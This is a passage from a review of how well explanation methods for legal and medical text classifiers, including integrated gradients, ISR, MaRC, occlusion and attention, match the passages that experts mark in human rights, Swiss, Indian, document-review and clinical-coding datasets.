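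In the 50 cases, the lawyer found the silver rationales incomplete, and some included facts that the Court had mentioned only for technical reasons, such as a national court's rejection of the applicant's claims. Five versions of the model nevertheless ranked in essentially the same order whether they were scored against silver or gold rationales, which Chalkidis and colleagues take to suggest that silver rationales may be good enough for comparing systems. This is weak evidence, because the five versions scored between 48.9% and 53.6% against the lawyer's gold rationales, and a single version's score varied about as much between training runs.

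### Paragraph scores and the Court's references

Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, tested explanations of a classifier for the harder task. For each article, the classifier predicted whether the applicant had invoked it and won, invoked it and lost, or never invoked it. They summed integrated gradients over each paragraph and compared the totals with the silver rationales.

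They also tested contrastive explanations, which show why a model chose one label instead of a particular alternative. Suppose the model predicts that an applicant invoked the right to a fair trial and lost. A paragraph describing the trial shows that this right is at issue, but it supports both outcomes equally. A contrastive explanation should therefore give it a score near 0 when the alternative is "invoked and won". The method keeps only the part of the network's internal representation that separates the two labels, masks each paragraph in turn, and measures how much that part changes.

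Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured the match with Spearman rank correlation, which is near 0 if a paragraph's score is unrelated to whether the Court referred to it. The table gives their results.

| Outcome for the article | Integrated gradients | Contrastive explanations | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoked, violation found | −0.003 | 0.088 | −0.016 |
| Invoked, no violation | 0.018 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
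| Not invoked | −0.036 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

Even a perfect explanation could not reach a correlation of 1, because the silver rationales only divide paragraphs into two groups. If the Court refers to 31% of the paragraphs, the highest possible correlation is about 0.80. The observed correlations are still close to zero, and the largest, 0.094, is not statistically significant. Its p-value implies that it was calculated from only about 160 paragraphs.

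The comparison has faults that would hide a real match. The silver rationales list the paragraphs the Court referred to in the whole judgment, without linking them to articles, so a fact that matters only for the right to family life also counts as correct for the right to a fair trial. When the applicant never invoked an article, there is no correct answer for that article. The classifier, LEGAL-BERT (a version of BERT trained on legal text), also accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so it misses most of a long case.

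Staliūnaitė and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Longformer, a model designed for long documents. No correlation exceeded 0.06 in absolute value. For violations, the contrastive result changed from 0.088 to −0.060. Both values were statistically significant, so significance is weak evidence here that a method works. The silver rationales do contain some signal, because the model that selected its own paragraphs matched them more often than chance (45.1% against 30.2%) without training on them.

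Poor predictions are another possible reason for the low correlations, but at most a partial one. The classifier was bad at recognizing unsuccessful complaints, with an F1 score of only 0.17. Of the 842 in the test set, it identified 87 and labelled 580 as complaints that nobody had made. An explanation of such a model can hardly reveal the legal grounds for rejecting a complaint. But the correlations were just as low for violations, where its F1 was 0.78, and they stayed low in a simpler version with only two outcomes.

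In one case the classifier was right but the explanations were confusing. A Slovenian father complained about his long fight for access to his daughter, and the Court found a violation of his right to family life but not of his right to a fair trial. For the fair trial prediction, the contrastive method gave its highest score to a paragraph in which a court dismissed his request because he had not submitted the required documents. That is a sensible reason to find no violation, and the Court referred to the same paragraph. The paragraph it scored second highest describes the mother's refusal to cooperate with supervised visits, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues read as helping the father. Integrated gradients gave its highest score to a paragraph in which the girl seemed pleased to see him. These last two paragraphs are relevant to the dispute but are poor reasons for the prediction.

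### Erasing legal concepts

Paragraph scores can't show whether a model uses an abstract idea such as "unreasonable delay", which may depend on dates scattered through a case. Concept erasure tests for this inside the network. Researchers train a linear classifier to detect the concept from the list of numbers the network uses to represent the case. They then remove the directions in those numbers that reveal the concept, until linear classifiers can do no better than always guessing the more common answer. If the model relied on the concept, its predictions should get worse.

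Staliūnaitė and colleagues erased 20 concepts related to a fair trial, such as an impartial court and the chance to examine witnesses, along with seven types of legal argument. None of the erasures had a statistically significant effect on the predicted outcomes, and some scores rose slightly. They conclude that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

The experiment supports that conclusion less strongly than the summary suggests. For 11 of the 20 fair trial concepts, the detector had an F1 of 0 on the test cases even before erasure, so there was no detectable concept to remove. The model may lack those concepts, but erasing them adds no evidence. The test sets were also too small to detect a moderate effect. The reported accuracies are consistent with 32 cases for the fair trial concepts and 22 for the arguments.

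The largest reported fall, 0.26, is doubtful for another reason. The F1 for unsuccessful complaints fell from 0.39 to 0.13 after erasing some of the argument types. However, the 0.39 appears to come from the fair trial cases and the 0.13 from the other set, so the fall probably reflects a difference between the two sets of cases rather than the loss of a concept.

### Correcting the data

Namazov and colleagues found that an older dataset of the Court's judgments, published in 2019, listed 5,263 cases as non-violations when only 1,143 were. Most of the others were inadmissible, meaning that the Court had rejected the application without deciding whether the state had breached the Convention. In others, the Court had found a violation, but the program that assigned the labels missed it because the conclusion did not use the expected words. A classifier trained on those labels would partly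 learn to recognize inadmissible applications. In the dataset with paragraph rationales, 1,005 of the 1,045 non-violation labels were correct, so label errors are unlikely to explain the near-zero correlations.

For their own dataset, Namazov and colleagues collected about 390,000 records from HUDOC and worked with a lawyer to filter them. They kept 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without, then drew a balanced set for their experiments. To get around the short window, they split each case into blocks of 512 tokens, ran LEGAL-BERT on all of them and combined the results. The classifier's F1 was 0.77 overall, 0.83 for the right to private and family life, and 0.76 for the right to a fair trial. These scores are far from perfect, but they make the classifier a reasonable model to explain.

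### Two methods that search for a rationale

Namazov and colleagues focused on two methods that explain a classifier's output by selecting passages from the text. One is ISR, which *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* introduced. It assumes that no single scoring method is best for every document. For each case, ISR computes seven sets of token scores, including integrated gradients, LIME, attention and random scores, and uses them to form candidate rationales of different lengths. It then keeps the candidate that changes the model's output most when masked. The original version picks one rationale per text, but Namazov and colleagues let it pick several for each court case, each an unbroken run of at least five tokens.

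The other method is MaRC, short for Mask-based Rationale Creation, from Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*. It gives each word a weight λ between 0 and 1 and replaces the word's embedding x with a mixture of x and a blank b:

λx + (1 − λ)b

A word with a weight of 1 stays intact, and a word with a weight of 0 disappears. MaRC also builds the opposite text, in which the weights are reversed. It then uses gradients to adjust all the weights until this total is as small as possible:

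−L(kept text) + L(removed text) + penalty for length + penalty for fragments

L is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its predicted label. The total is therefore small only when the kept text produces the prediction and the removed text doesn't. The length penalty grows with the average weight. MaRC also lets each word's weight influence its neighbours and rewards a wide influence, so that it tends to select whole phrases rather than fragments.

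The table shows these methods' scores for normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness, where higher is better. The last two columns give the classifier's F1 score when it receives only the rationale, which should be high, and when it receives only the rest of the text, which should be low.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, rationale only | F1, rationale removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
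| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attention × its gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Integrated gradients did about as well as random scores, and slightly worse on comprehensiveness. On these tests, which don't measure agreement with lawyers, the passages it ranked highest mattered to the classifier about as much as passages chosen at random. If that is right, there is little reason to expect its heat maps to match the passages a lawyer would choose, and a poor match is little evidence of whether the classifier reasons like a lawyer.

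The tests themselves may also be flawed. Masking random passages moved the prediction 45% of the way towards its value for a blank document, so the gaps alone caused much of the change. El Kacemi and colleagues found a similar lack of sensitivity on another classifier of the Court's cases. Keeping only the top 1% of tokens by integrated gradients changed the predicted probability by 0.128 on average, and keeping the top 10% still changed it by 0.124. SHAP gave nearly identical figures, but the researchers computed it from only 128 masked copies of each document, too few to determine separate scores for up to 512 tokens. They did not report scores for random tokens, so it is unclear whether either method beat chance on this classifier.

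MaRC clearly scored best on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but its formula rewards almost exactly those two qualities, so its lead is weak evidence that it found what drove the model's predictions. ISR has a similar overlap with comprehensiveness, because it picks the candidate whose removal changes the output most. It did well on that measure but scored close to random on sufficiency. Length does not explain MaRC's lead over ISR, since MaRC selected about 519 tokens per case and ISR about 570.

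The methods rank differently by F1. With only the passages that attention ranked highest, the classifier's F1 was 0.73, almost as high as on the full text, although the passages' sufficiency was only 0.26. The two measures can differ because F1 depends on whether the predicted labels are correct, while sufficiency measures confidence. If the probability of a violation is 0.95 for the full text, 0.60 for the rationale and 0.50 for a blank text, the label stays the same but normalized sufficiency is only 0.22. MaRC's result is harder to reconcile, because F1 fell to 0.58 when it should have stayed near 0.77 if MaRC's passages preserved the classifier's predictions.

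Namazov and colleagues also ran ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, which removes the same share of tokens for every method. Attention did best on this test, and ISR beat MaRC, reversing their order on the normalized measures. The researchers suspect that ISR and MaRC depend on whole passages, while methods that rank single tokens well score higher on ROAR. ROAR also tests retrained models instead of the original one, so its results need not agree with the normalized measures. A developer who picked a method by its scores would have chosen a different one depending on the test.

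### The expert's verdict

Namazov and colleagues compared passages selected by ISR, MaRC and a legal expert from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about a fair trial and five about private and family life. A second expert read each set of passages and decided whether it supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to establish one. ISR's passages met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven.

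Many of the passages were unreadable. From *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a Moscow flat, ISR extracted 25 fragments, including "the city . 6 . on an" and ". f . sold the". The expert commented, "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all." More than half of the fragments run across the start of a numbered paragraph and include its number. The classifier may respond to these boundaries, or the scoring methods may put high scores on punctuation, as attention does on medical notes.

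The human expert chose fewer and longer passages, 91 across the ten cases compared with 108 for ISR and 168 for MaRC. In *Vassallo v. Hungary*, where a father sought the return of his two children from Hungary, the expert's passages describe in order how the family lived in Spain, the mother went to Hungary with the children and announced that she would settle there, the father applied for their return, and the courts ordered it. MaRC's selection begins with a clear statement of the complaint but then breaks off in the middle of sentences.

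The settings partly explain this. A method that may select as few as five tokens will often select only part of a sentence, though a program could easily expand each fragment to the full sentence. The expert's passages also appeared as normal text, while the machine's appeared in lower case, with stray spaces and markers for unknown characters, so the second expert could easily tell them apart. Cleaner formatting would make the extracts easier to read, but it might not make them more relevant. Even when Staliūnaitė and colleagues scored whole paragraphs, integrated gradients and contrastive explanations had almost no relation to the Court's references.

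With only ten cases and one judge, the results are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 35% to 93% for MaRC and 55% to almost 100% for ISR, so the study can't show that MaRC is better. Namazov and colleagues describe the human passages as far more sufficient but don't report how many passed, so it is hard to know how strict the second expert was.

An earlier round of the project supports the overall verdict. Several experts judged individual passages from five other cases, and by majority vote only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported a violation. The experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR, much higher than the mean kappa of 0.24 between the two lawyers who marked the RAVE cases. The tasks differ, but lawyers seem to find it easier to agree that a passage is useless than to agree on which passage is best.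 Disagreement between experts therefore does not convincingly explain these results.

### Language models as judges

The expert study cost thousands of euros for ten cases, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the second expert. They gave the same 30 sets of passages to three downloadable models, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, and asked the same two questions. Llama agreed most with the expert, with a kappa of 0.40 on sufficiency and 0.29 on support, though the confidence interval for support included zero.

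Showing the models some of the expert's verdicts on other cases did not reliably help. Gemma improved from −0.23 to 0.15 on support, but Llama fell from 0.29 to 0.12. All three models correctly rejected the 25 fragments from *Malayevy v. Russia*, which were obvious failures.

The models sometimes agreed with each other much more than with the expert. When Mixtral and Gemma received the expert's verdicts in polished wording, they reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only 0.19 and 0.21 with the expert. Language models therefore need to be checked against a lawyer even when they agree with each other. Namazov and colleagues chose open models so that others could repeat the experiment. Much more capable models are now available and might do better, but testing this would require more than 30 sets of passages.

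## Do other courts and other legal texts give the same result?

Explanations match legal reasoning only weakly in human rights cases, but this might be specific to the Strasbourg court, which applies unusually abstract law. Researchers have made similar comparisons on Swiss and Indian appeals and on company documents in American lawsuits. Reported agreement ranges from chance to fairly good, but much of that variation comes from how each study measured agreement.

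### Sentences for and against a Swiss judgment

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court hears appeals from lower courts and writes its judgments in German, French or Italian. Classifiers for these cases receive the facts and predict whether the court approved or dismissed the appeal. Santosh and colleagues tested explanations of such classifiers on 108 cases, 36 in each language, half approved and half dismissed. Two law students and a lawyer marked the sentences, or parts of sentences, that supported the judgment and those that opposed it, and everything else counted as neutral. Most legal datasets record only the passages that favour the outcome, so researchers can't use them to check whether a model mistakes evidence for one side for evidence for the other.

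The researchers used occlusion on the 74 cases from the test set. They deleted one, two, three or four sentences with the same label and measured how the model's confidence changed. They closed the gaps so the shortened text still looked natural. They labelled the deleted text "supports" if confidence fell and "opposes" if it rose. They then compared these labels with the experts' and computed an F1 score for each label, on a scale of 0 to 100.

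The table gives the range of "supports" scores for six models. The last two columns show what a program would score by choosing "supports" or "opposes" with equal probability, or by always answering "supports". These scores are calculated from the number of deletions with each expert label.

| Language | Six models | Coin toss | Always "supports" |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 15.1 to 27.0 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
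| French | 40.2 to 48.5 | 43.8 | 56.0 |
| Italian | 11.2 to 19.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

The French scores are by far the highest but the least impressive. In French, 39% of the deletions were supporting text, against 10% in German and 2% in Italian, so a guess of "supports" is right much more often. Three of the six French models did worse than a coin toss, and none did as well as a program that gives the same answer every time. The Italian scores are three to five times what guessing could achieve, which is the study's clearest sign of real agreement, although it depends on only 50 supporting sentences from 23 cases.

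None of the models was good at finding text that opposed the judgment. Their F1 scores for "opposes" were between 0.5 and 3.8, about the same as a coin toss in German and slightly below that in French and Italian. The experts also found opposing sentences hardest to identify and disagreed about them most.

### Why almost nothing came out as neutral

About 85% of the deletions removed only neutral sentences, but the labelling rule could rarely label them neutral. It used only the sign of the change in confidence, so a deletion counted as neutral only if the confidence stayed exactly the same. A network's output almost always changes a little when its input does. If the confidence falls from 0.8000 to 0.7997, the rule labels the deleted text "supports", just as it would if the confidence fell to 0.40. The F1 score for "neutral" was below 20 for every model and below 7 in French and Italian.

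These mislabelled neutral sentences also lower the other scores. Suppose a German model responded correctly to every supporting and opposing sentence, and its tiny responses to neutral sentences were positive half the time and negative the other half. Its F1 for "supports" would be only about 31, because more than 5,000 neutral sentences would be labelled "supports" along with the 1,243 correct ones. The best German model's score of 27 is therefore much closer to the practical limit than it looks. Counting changes below a minimum, such as 0.01, as neutral would fix most of this, and researchers could choose the minimum using separate cases. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure would account for the size of the change.

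The scores are also hard to interpret because the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of marked sentences. A case with 12 supporting sentences yields 495 groups of four, while a case with four yields one. In French, groups of four account for 60% of all supporting deletions, so a few cases with many marked sentences probably dominate the result.

The experts also marked what supports the court's judgment, whereas occlusion measures what supports the model's prediction. If the model wrongly predicts a dismissal, a sentence that favours approval should lower the model's confidence in dismissal, and deleting the sentence should raise that confidence. The rule then labels the sentence "opposes", although the experts labelled it "supports" and the explanation is faithful to the model.

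### Do better models have better explanations?

Santosh and colleagues conclude that better predictions do not necessarily come with better explanations. In French, the model that predicted outcomes best (F1 of 71.8) had the lowest score for "supports". For another model, trained on all three languages together, adding machine-translated cases to the training data improved predictions in every language but lowered the "supports" score from 27.0 to 22.0 in German and from 48.5 to 45.7 in French.

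In Italian, unlike in French, models that predicted better also tended to explain better. The six Italian models rank in the same order on both measures, except that the two weakest predictors swap places. Italian is also the only language where every model clearly beat guessing, so French may show no link only because its scores contain little information. Six models per language are too few to establish whether prediction and explanation quality are linked.

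A study of Indian law also found that explanations improved along with predictions. In *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain*, Paul, Goyal and colleagues (2022) took LEGAL-BERT, which was trained on European, British and American legal text, and continued its training on about 5.4 million Indian court documents, which contain many local words such as "lathi" (stick) and "daroga" (constable). The retrained model outperformed the others on almost every task. Its attention scores also matched legal experts' scores more closely on a small set of Indian appeals. This makes the model's attention more plausible, but attention weights can be a poor guide to what changes a prediction.

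Developers may also want to make a model fairer, but the effect on explanations is harder to interpret. El Kacemi and colleagues tried to weaken stereotypes in a human rights classifier by retraining it with a penalty that pushed apart its internal representations of opposite words describing warmth or competence, two qualities on which people commonly stereotype social groups. The retraining left the model no fairer and made sufficiency worse. Keeping only the top 5% of tokens by SHAP score changed the predicted probability by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.128 before the retraining.

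El Kacemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same words paired at random, so that the pairs no longer expressed any opposition. The change rose by a similar amount, from 0.123 to 0.162. Removing stereotypes was therefore not the cause, and any penalty of this form seems to have the effect.

The explanations themselves probably did not become less faithful. With integrated gradients, the retrained model's probability changed by 0.168 when it received the top 1% of tokens and by 0.257 when it received the top 10%. More of the important words should bring the output closer to the original prediction, so the change should have been smaller with 10%. The penalty may have changed how the model responds to mostly blank text, and El Kacemi and colleagues accept that this may be part of the reason. Edin and colleagues' objection to comparing raw deletion scores between models also applies,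 since the original and retrained classifiers may have different best possible scores.

### Swapping the lower court's name

The Swiss cases allowed a cleaner test for one shortcut, relying on the name of the lower court. The facts of each appeal include the name of the court whose decision is under review, usually in about seven words out of 350. Santosh and colleagues replaced that name with the names of other lower courts and changed nothing else. Because the altered document is still complete, a change in the prediction is much more likely to come from the name itself than it would be in a document with gaps.

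The swaps changed the models' confidence by 1 to 6.5 percentage points on average. They reversed the predicted outcome in 0.6% to 9.2% of the altered texts, depending on the model and language. In German, every model switched from approval to dismissal more often than the reverse. The two Italian models with the best "supports" scores also reversed most often, at about 9% each. A model can therefore match experts' judgments on some sentences and still rely on a feature that is legally irrelevant to the appeal.

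A court's name may still help a model predict. If one lower court makes more mistakes than others, more appeals against its decisions will succeed. The name may also indicate the kind of case. Replacing a criminal court's name with that of a social insurance court would make the document inconsistent, and some of the reversals may come from such mismatches.

An auditor could also use the experiment's method to check a heat map without an expert. If replacing a name reverses the prediction but the heat map gives that name a score near 0, the heat map fails to show something the model used. The auditor could run the same test on the regional court in the custody example, or on any other name or date that should not affect the prediction.

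### Indian appeals

*ILDC for CJPE* (Malik et al., 2021) introduced the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC), a set of about 35,000 Supreme Court cases for predicting whether an appeal succeeds and explaining the prediction. Five legal experts wrote explanations for 56 of the cases. According to the survey *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence* (2023), the experts also ranked their explanations by importance to the judgment. Malik and colleagues used occlusion to find the passages that most affected their classifier, and these differed significantly from the passages the experts chose.

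A later dataset, PredEx, has explanations for many more cases. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024) introduced PredEx and trains language models to predict and explain the outcomes of appeals. The PredEx test set alone has 3,044 cases from the Supreme Court and various high courts, according to *Vichara* (2026), a later system for the same task. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) used PredEx to compare several explanation methods on one classifier, a RoBERTa language model trained to predict the outcomes of appeals.

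Law students had marked the passages they considered responsible for each judgment. Rawal and colleagues measured how well the token scores separated marked passages from unmarked ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a marked passage gets a higher score than an unmarked one, here with more weight on longer passages. The AUROC should be about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the marks, and it is 1 if they separate the passages perfectly.

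| Method | Weighted AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.47 |

All four methods did better than random scores, a more encouraging result than the near-zero correlations on human rights cases. But the test was easier in several ways. Rawal and colleagues removed every case the classifier got wrong, because the students had explained the real outcome, not the model's mistake. This avoids the mismatch in the Swiss test but leaves out the predictions that most need explaining. They also dropped cases with marked or unmarked passages shorter than 75 characters. They explained 101 of the 502 remaining cases.

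The classifier also received much of the court's own reasoning. In a tax appeal that Rawal and colleagues show, the text includes the judge's view of "the proper test to apply" and the conclusion that the amounts claimed are not deductible. A lawyer would mark those sentences, and a classifier could easily learn that such wording means the appeal fails. In the Strasbourg and Swiss experiments, the models had to predict the outcome from the facts alone. High agreement on PredEx may therefore show mainly that both the classifier and the students can recognize where a judge states a conclusion.

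LIME may have scored low because of the unit of text it scores. Rawal and colleagues used its standard setting for text, which gives a word the same score wherever it appears. If "deductible" occurs in both a marked and an unmarked passage, LIME can't score one occurrence higher than the other. The version of SHAP they used masks neighbouring tokens in groups, which suits a test that compares whole passages. Using a different unit could narrow the gap between the two methods without changing the classifier.

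### Predicting the classifier instead of testing it

Rule of Thumb, the method that scored highest, is neither gradient-based nor perturbation-based. It fits one simple model to the classifier's outputs on many real documents:

C(x) ≈ F(sum of f(xⱼ) over the known tokens + G)

C(x) is the classifier's output for document x, f(xⱼ) is the score of token j, G is the best guess when no tokens are known, and F converts the total to a probability. During fitting, the program hides random tokens from the simple model so that the scores give a reasonable prediction from any part of a document. The classifier always receives the unaltered text. A token's score therefore measures how much seeing that token should change someone's expectation of the classifier's output.

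Rule of Thumb is useful when an auditor has a record of past predictions but cannot run the model. It is also much faster than SHAP after the first case. On a computer without a graphics processor, SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds per case, or about 37 hours for all 101 cases. Rule of Thumb took 1,160 seconds for the first case and less than a ten-thousandth of a second for each later one.

However, a token can help predict the classifier's output without affecting it. Suppose the custody classifier relies only on the regional court's name, and most cases from that court also mention the same prison. Rule of Thumb would probably give the prison a high score, because knowing the prison helps predict the output. Occlusion would give it 0, because deleting it would not change the output. Agreement with law students cannot show which score is more faithful. Rawal and colleagues similarly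 note that their measure of quality covers only agreement with the students.

Rule of Thumb's lead over SHAP is also small, at 0.03. Chance alone can apparently move a result by that much, since random scores got 0.47 when they should get about 0.50. The gap between these two methods and integrated gradients is large enough to take more seriously, at least for this classifier.

### What happens when people see the explanations

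Górski and Ramakrishna (2021), in *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, asked legal professionals to judge how accurate the explanations of a legal text classifier were. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method from image recognition. These judgements measure the explanations' plausibility rather than their faithfulness to the classifier. The researchers also asked the professionals what they would want from an explainable system for legal decisions, as a pilot for a larger survey.

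Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which process a text through small overlapping windows. It weights the network's internal signals at each position by the gradient of the predicted category's score. Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski (2020) applied it to sentences from American decisions on veterans' disability claims in *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline*. The classifier labelled each sentence by its role, such as evidence or a legal rule. For one correctly classified evidence sentence, Grad-CAM's heat map was strongest on "medical records", a phrase a lawyer would hope to see highlighted. For a misclassified sentence, no words stood out.

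The heat maps also changed a great deal when the researchers changed how the network represented words. Two versions of the classifier had similar accuracy, 79% and 85%, but on average only 26% of the words that either version highlighted strongly were highlighted by both. A lawyer who approves of one version's heat maps has therefore learned little about the other's.

Explanations might also help people work faster or make fewer mistakes. Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, built a classifier that highlighted text according to its attention weights and tested the highlights on 61 people. The highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of their decisions. The researchers also developed an alternative for disputes over internet domain names, which labels passages with legal findings, such as whether someone registered a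 name in bad faith. These labels are closer than highlighted words to the terms a lawyer would use in an argument.

In *Towards Explainable AI* (2021), people reviewed machine-written summaries of legal documents with and without highlights showing where each summary came from. Highlights based on attention made reviewers significantly faster, but highlights from a separate source-tracing method did not. This result may not carry over to predictions of outcomes, because tracing a summary sentence to its source requires much less legal judgement than deciding a case.

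### Finding the relevant passage in company documents

Document review is probably the legal task with the most marked passages. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents covered by the other side's requests, which lawyers call "responsive" documents. Companies use classifiers to find them among hundreds of thousands of emails and files. One responsive passage is enough to make a whole document responsive, so the reference answer is much clearer than in a court case, where many facts may matter together.

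*Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues, 2019) used 688,294 documents from a real case. The reviewing attorneys had marked the text that made each responsive document responsive. After the researchers removed very short, very long and untraceable passages, 23,791 responsive documents with marked passages remained. The passages averaged 52 words and the documents 970.

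Their classifier was a logistic regression on word frequencies, which is far simpler than a neural network. To explain a prediction, they cut the document into overlapping snippets, ran the classifier on each one alone and ranked them by score. This resembles a test of sufficiency, because it measures how strongly each short passage supports the label by itself. It is neither a gradient method nor occlusion. They counted a success if a top-ranked snippet overlapped the attorney's passage at all.

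The table shows how often the method succeeded. The chance figures are calculated for a document of average length with one marked passage of 52 words.

| Snippet length | Top snippet | By chance | Any of top five | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 44% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| 100 words | 51% | 15% | 82% | 59% |
| 200 words | 60% | 23% | 89% | 81% |

The highest success rate, 89%, is the least informative, because five 200-word snippets cover so much of an average document that a random choice would usually touch the marked passage. The 44% rate for a single 50-word snippet is more impressive, because it is more than four times the chance rate. Reading only that snippet would save an attorney about 920 words of reading per document, but it would miss the marked passage more than half the time.

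Chhatwal and colleagues also trained a second classifier on the passages the attorneys had marked, to see whether it would find similar passages better. With 50-word snippets, its top-ranked snippet was correct in 48% of documents, slightly more often than the ordinary classifier's. With 200-word snippets, it was correct in 45%, compared with 60% for the ordinary classifier. The researchers suggest that a model trained on short, relevant passages performs poorly on longer snippets because they contain irrelevant words.

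Marking passages takes attorneys longer than labelling whole documents, so it is rarely practical in paid work. In *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review*, Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for ways to train a passage finder from document labels alone. They also describe an occlusion method that ranks snippets by how far the document's score falls when each is removed. Like other occlusion methods, it may miss a subject that an email discusses in two places.

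### What holds across courts, and what depends on the unit

Explanations did not come close to reproducing experts' choices in human rights cases, Swiss and Indian appeals, or company emails. Models also responded to legally irrelevant details in more than one court system: the lower court's name in Switzerland, and mere mentions of medical examinations or appeals in Strasbourg. These findings do not depend on one court's style of writing.

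The ranking of methods carries over less well. On Indian appeals, integrated gradients matched the students' marks slightly better than LIME. On Namazov and colleagues' Strasbourg classifier, LIME did better than integrated gradients on faithfulness tests, where integrated gradients was hardly distinguishable from random scores. The two comparisons measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports choosing one method for every legal classifier.

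Agreement depends heavily on the size of the text unit compared. It was very low when researchers compared single words in human rights cases, and much higher when they compared long passages of Indian judgments or counted any overlap with a 200-word snippet as a match. Larger units make chance matches more likely, but whole paragraphs of Strasbourg cases still produced correlations close to zero. Agreement scores from two legal studies can therefore be compared only if both report what random choices would have scored with the same units and documents.

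## How closely do explanations match the evidence in clinical notes?

Explanations of medical coding models match the evidence experts marked much more closely than explanations of court predictions do, even when researchers compare single words. Chance also accounts for less of the agreement, because random highlights in a long hospital note almost never touch the marked evidence. But that evidence often just names the diagnosis, so a method can find it without showing much about how the model works.

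### One attention pattern per code

A hospital coder chooses from more than 140,000 codes. The model that Edin and colleagues tested builds on a language model pretrained on medical articles and clinical notes, and it predicts separately whether each code applies. Each code has its own attention weights over the note, so the word "hypertension" may get most of the attention for I10, the hypertension code, and almost none for a diabetes code.

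A note with 14 codes therefore has 14 heat maps. MDACE, the dataset of evidence marked by professional coders, also separates the evidence by code. This avoids a problem in the Strasbourg comparisons, where the reference answer does not show which article of the Convention a fact concerns.

The evidence for a code averages about two tokens and is usually close to the code in meaning, though often not in wording. Beckh and colleagues compared the marked evidence with the official title of each code. For "snoring" and "pericardial effusion", the evidence largely matched the title, but for most codes the two had almost no words in common. "HTN", for example, shares no word with "Essential (primary) hypertension". A model can still learn such abbreviations because the same few recur from note to note. A history of smoking is harder to learn because its 20 pieces of evidence in MDACE had 19 different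 wordings.

### Comparing methods with the coders' marks

Edin and colleagues trained their model on about 48,000 discharge summaries and tested its explanations on 61 others. They repeated the training ten times with different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and other random parts of training. For each code, they highlighted the tokens that scored above a cut-off and compared them with the coders' evidence.

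They also tested faithfulness by masking up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens (comprehensiveness) or keeping only those tokens (sufficiency). Both measures are the average fall in the code's probability as a share of its original value. The table shows the averages for the model with ordinary training.

| Method | F1 with coders' evidence | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
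|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Attention rollout | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Attention | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| AttInGrad | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

AttInGrad, which multiplies attention by Input×Gradient, best matched the evidence the coders marked. On average, about 1.6 of its five highest-scoring tokens were part of that evidence. It also had the best comprehensiveness, but the three gradient methods had slightly better sufficiency. Integrated gradients was at most trivially better than Input×Gradient on any of these measures, although it needs many more runs of the model.

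These faithfulness results are easier to trust than those for legal cases because of the scores for random tokens. When Edin and colleagues masked random tokens, the probability of a code fell by only 3%, whereas random gaps strongly affected the Strasbourg classifier of Namazov and colleagues. Edin and colleagues masked a smaller share of the text, but on their notes the gaps themselves clearly had little effect on the output.

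Attention was the least stable of the main methods. Its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.05 across the ten training runs, compared with 0.01 for Input×Gradient. In the worst runs, many of the tokens with the most attention were punctuation marks or other tokens without letters or digits. Such tokens make up 32% of the test notes but only 6% of the marked evidence. The highlighted punctuation was useless to a coder, and the lower comprehensiveness in those runs shows that it was also a poor guide to which text the model's predictions depended on.

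When Edin and colleagues set the scores of these tokens to zero, attention's F1 rose from about 0.37 to 0.40. AttInGrad's F1 rose only slightly, from about 0.42 to just over 0.42, and stayed higher than attention's. AttInGrad's advantage therefore comes partly from filtering out punctuation, but the experiment does not show where the rest comes from.

### Can training make the explanations better?

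Cheng and colleagues, who built MDACE, trained a coding model to attend to the words that coders marked. When Edin and colleagues repeated this, the F1 of attention rose from 0.37 to 0.42, but the F1 of Input×Gradient stayed at 0.32. If the model had learned to rely on different words, the gradient scores should have improved too. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mainly corrects attention as an explanation and does little to change how the model chooses codes.

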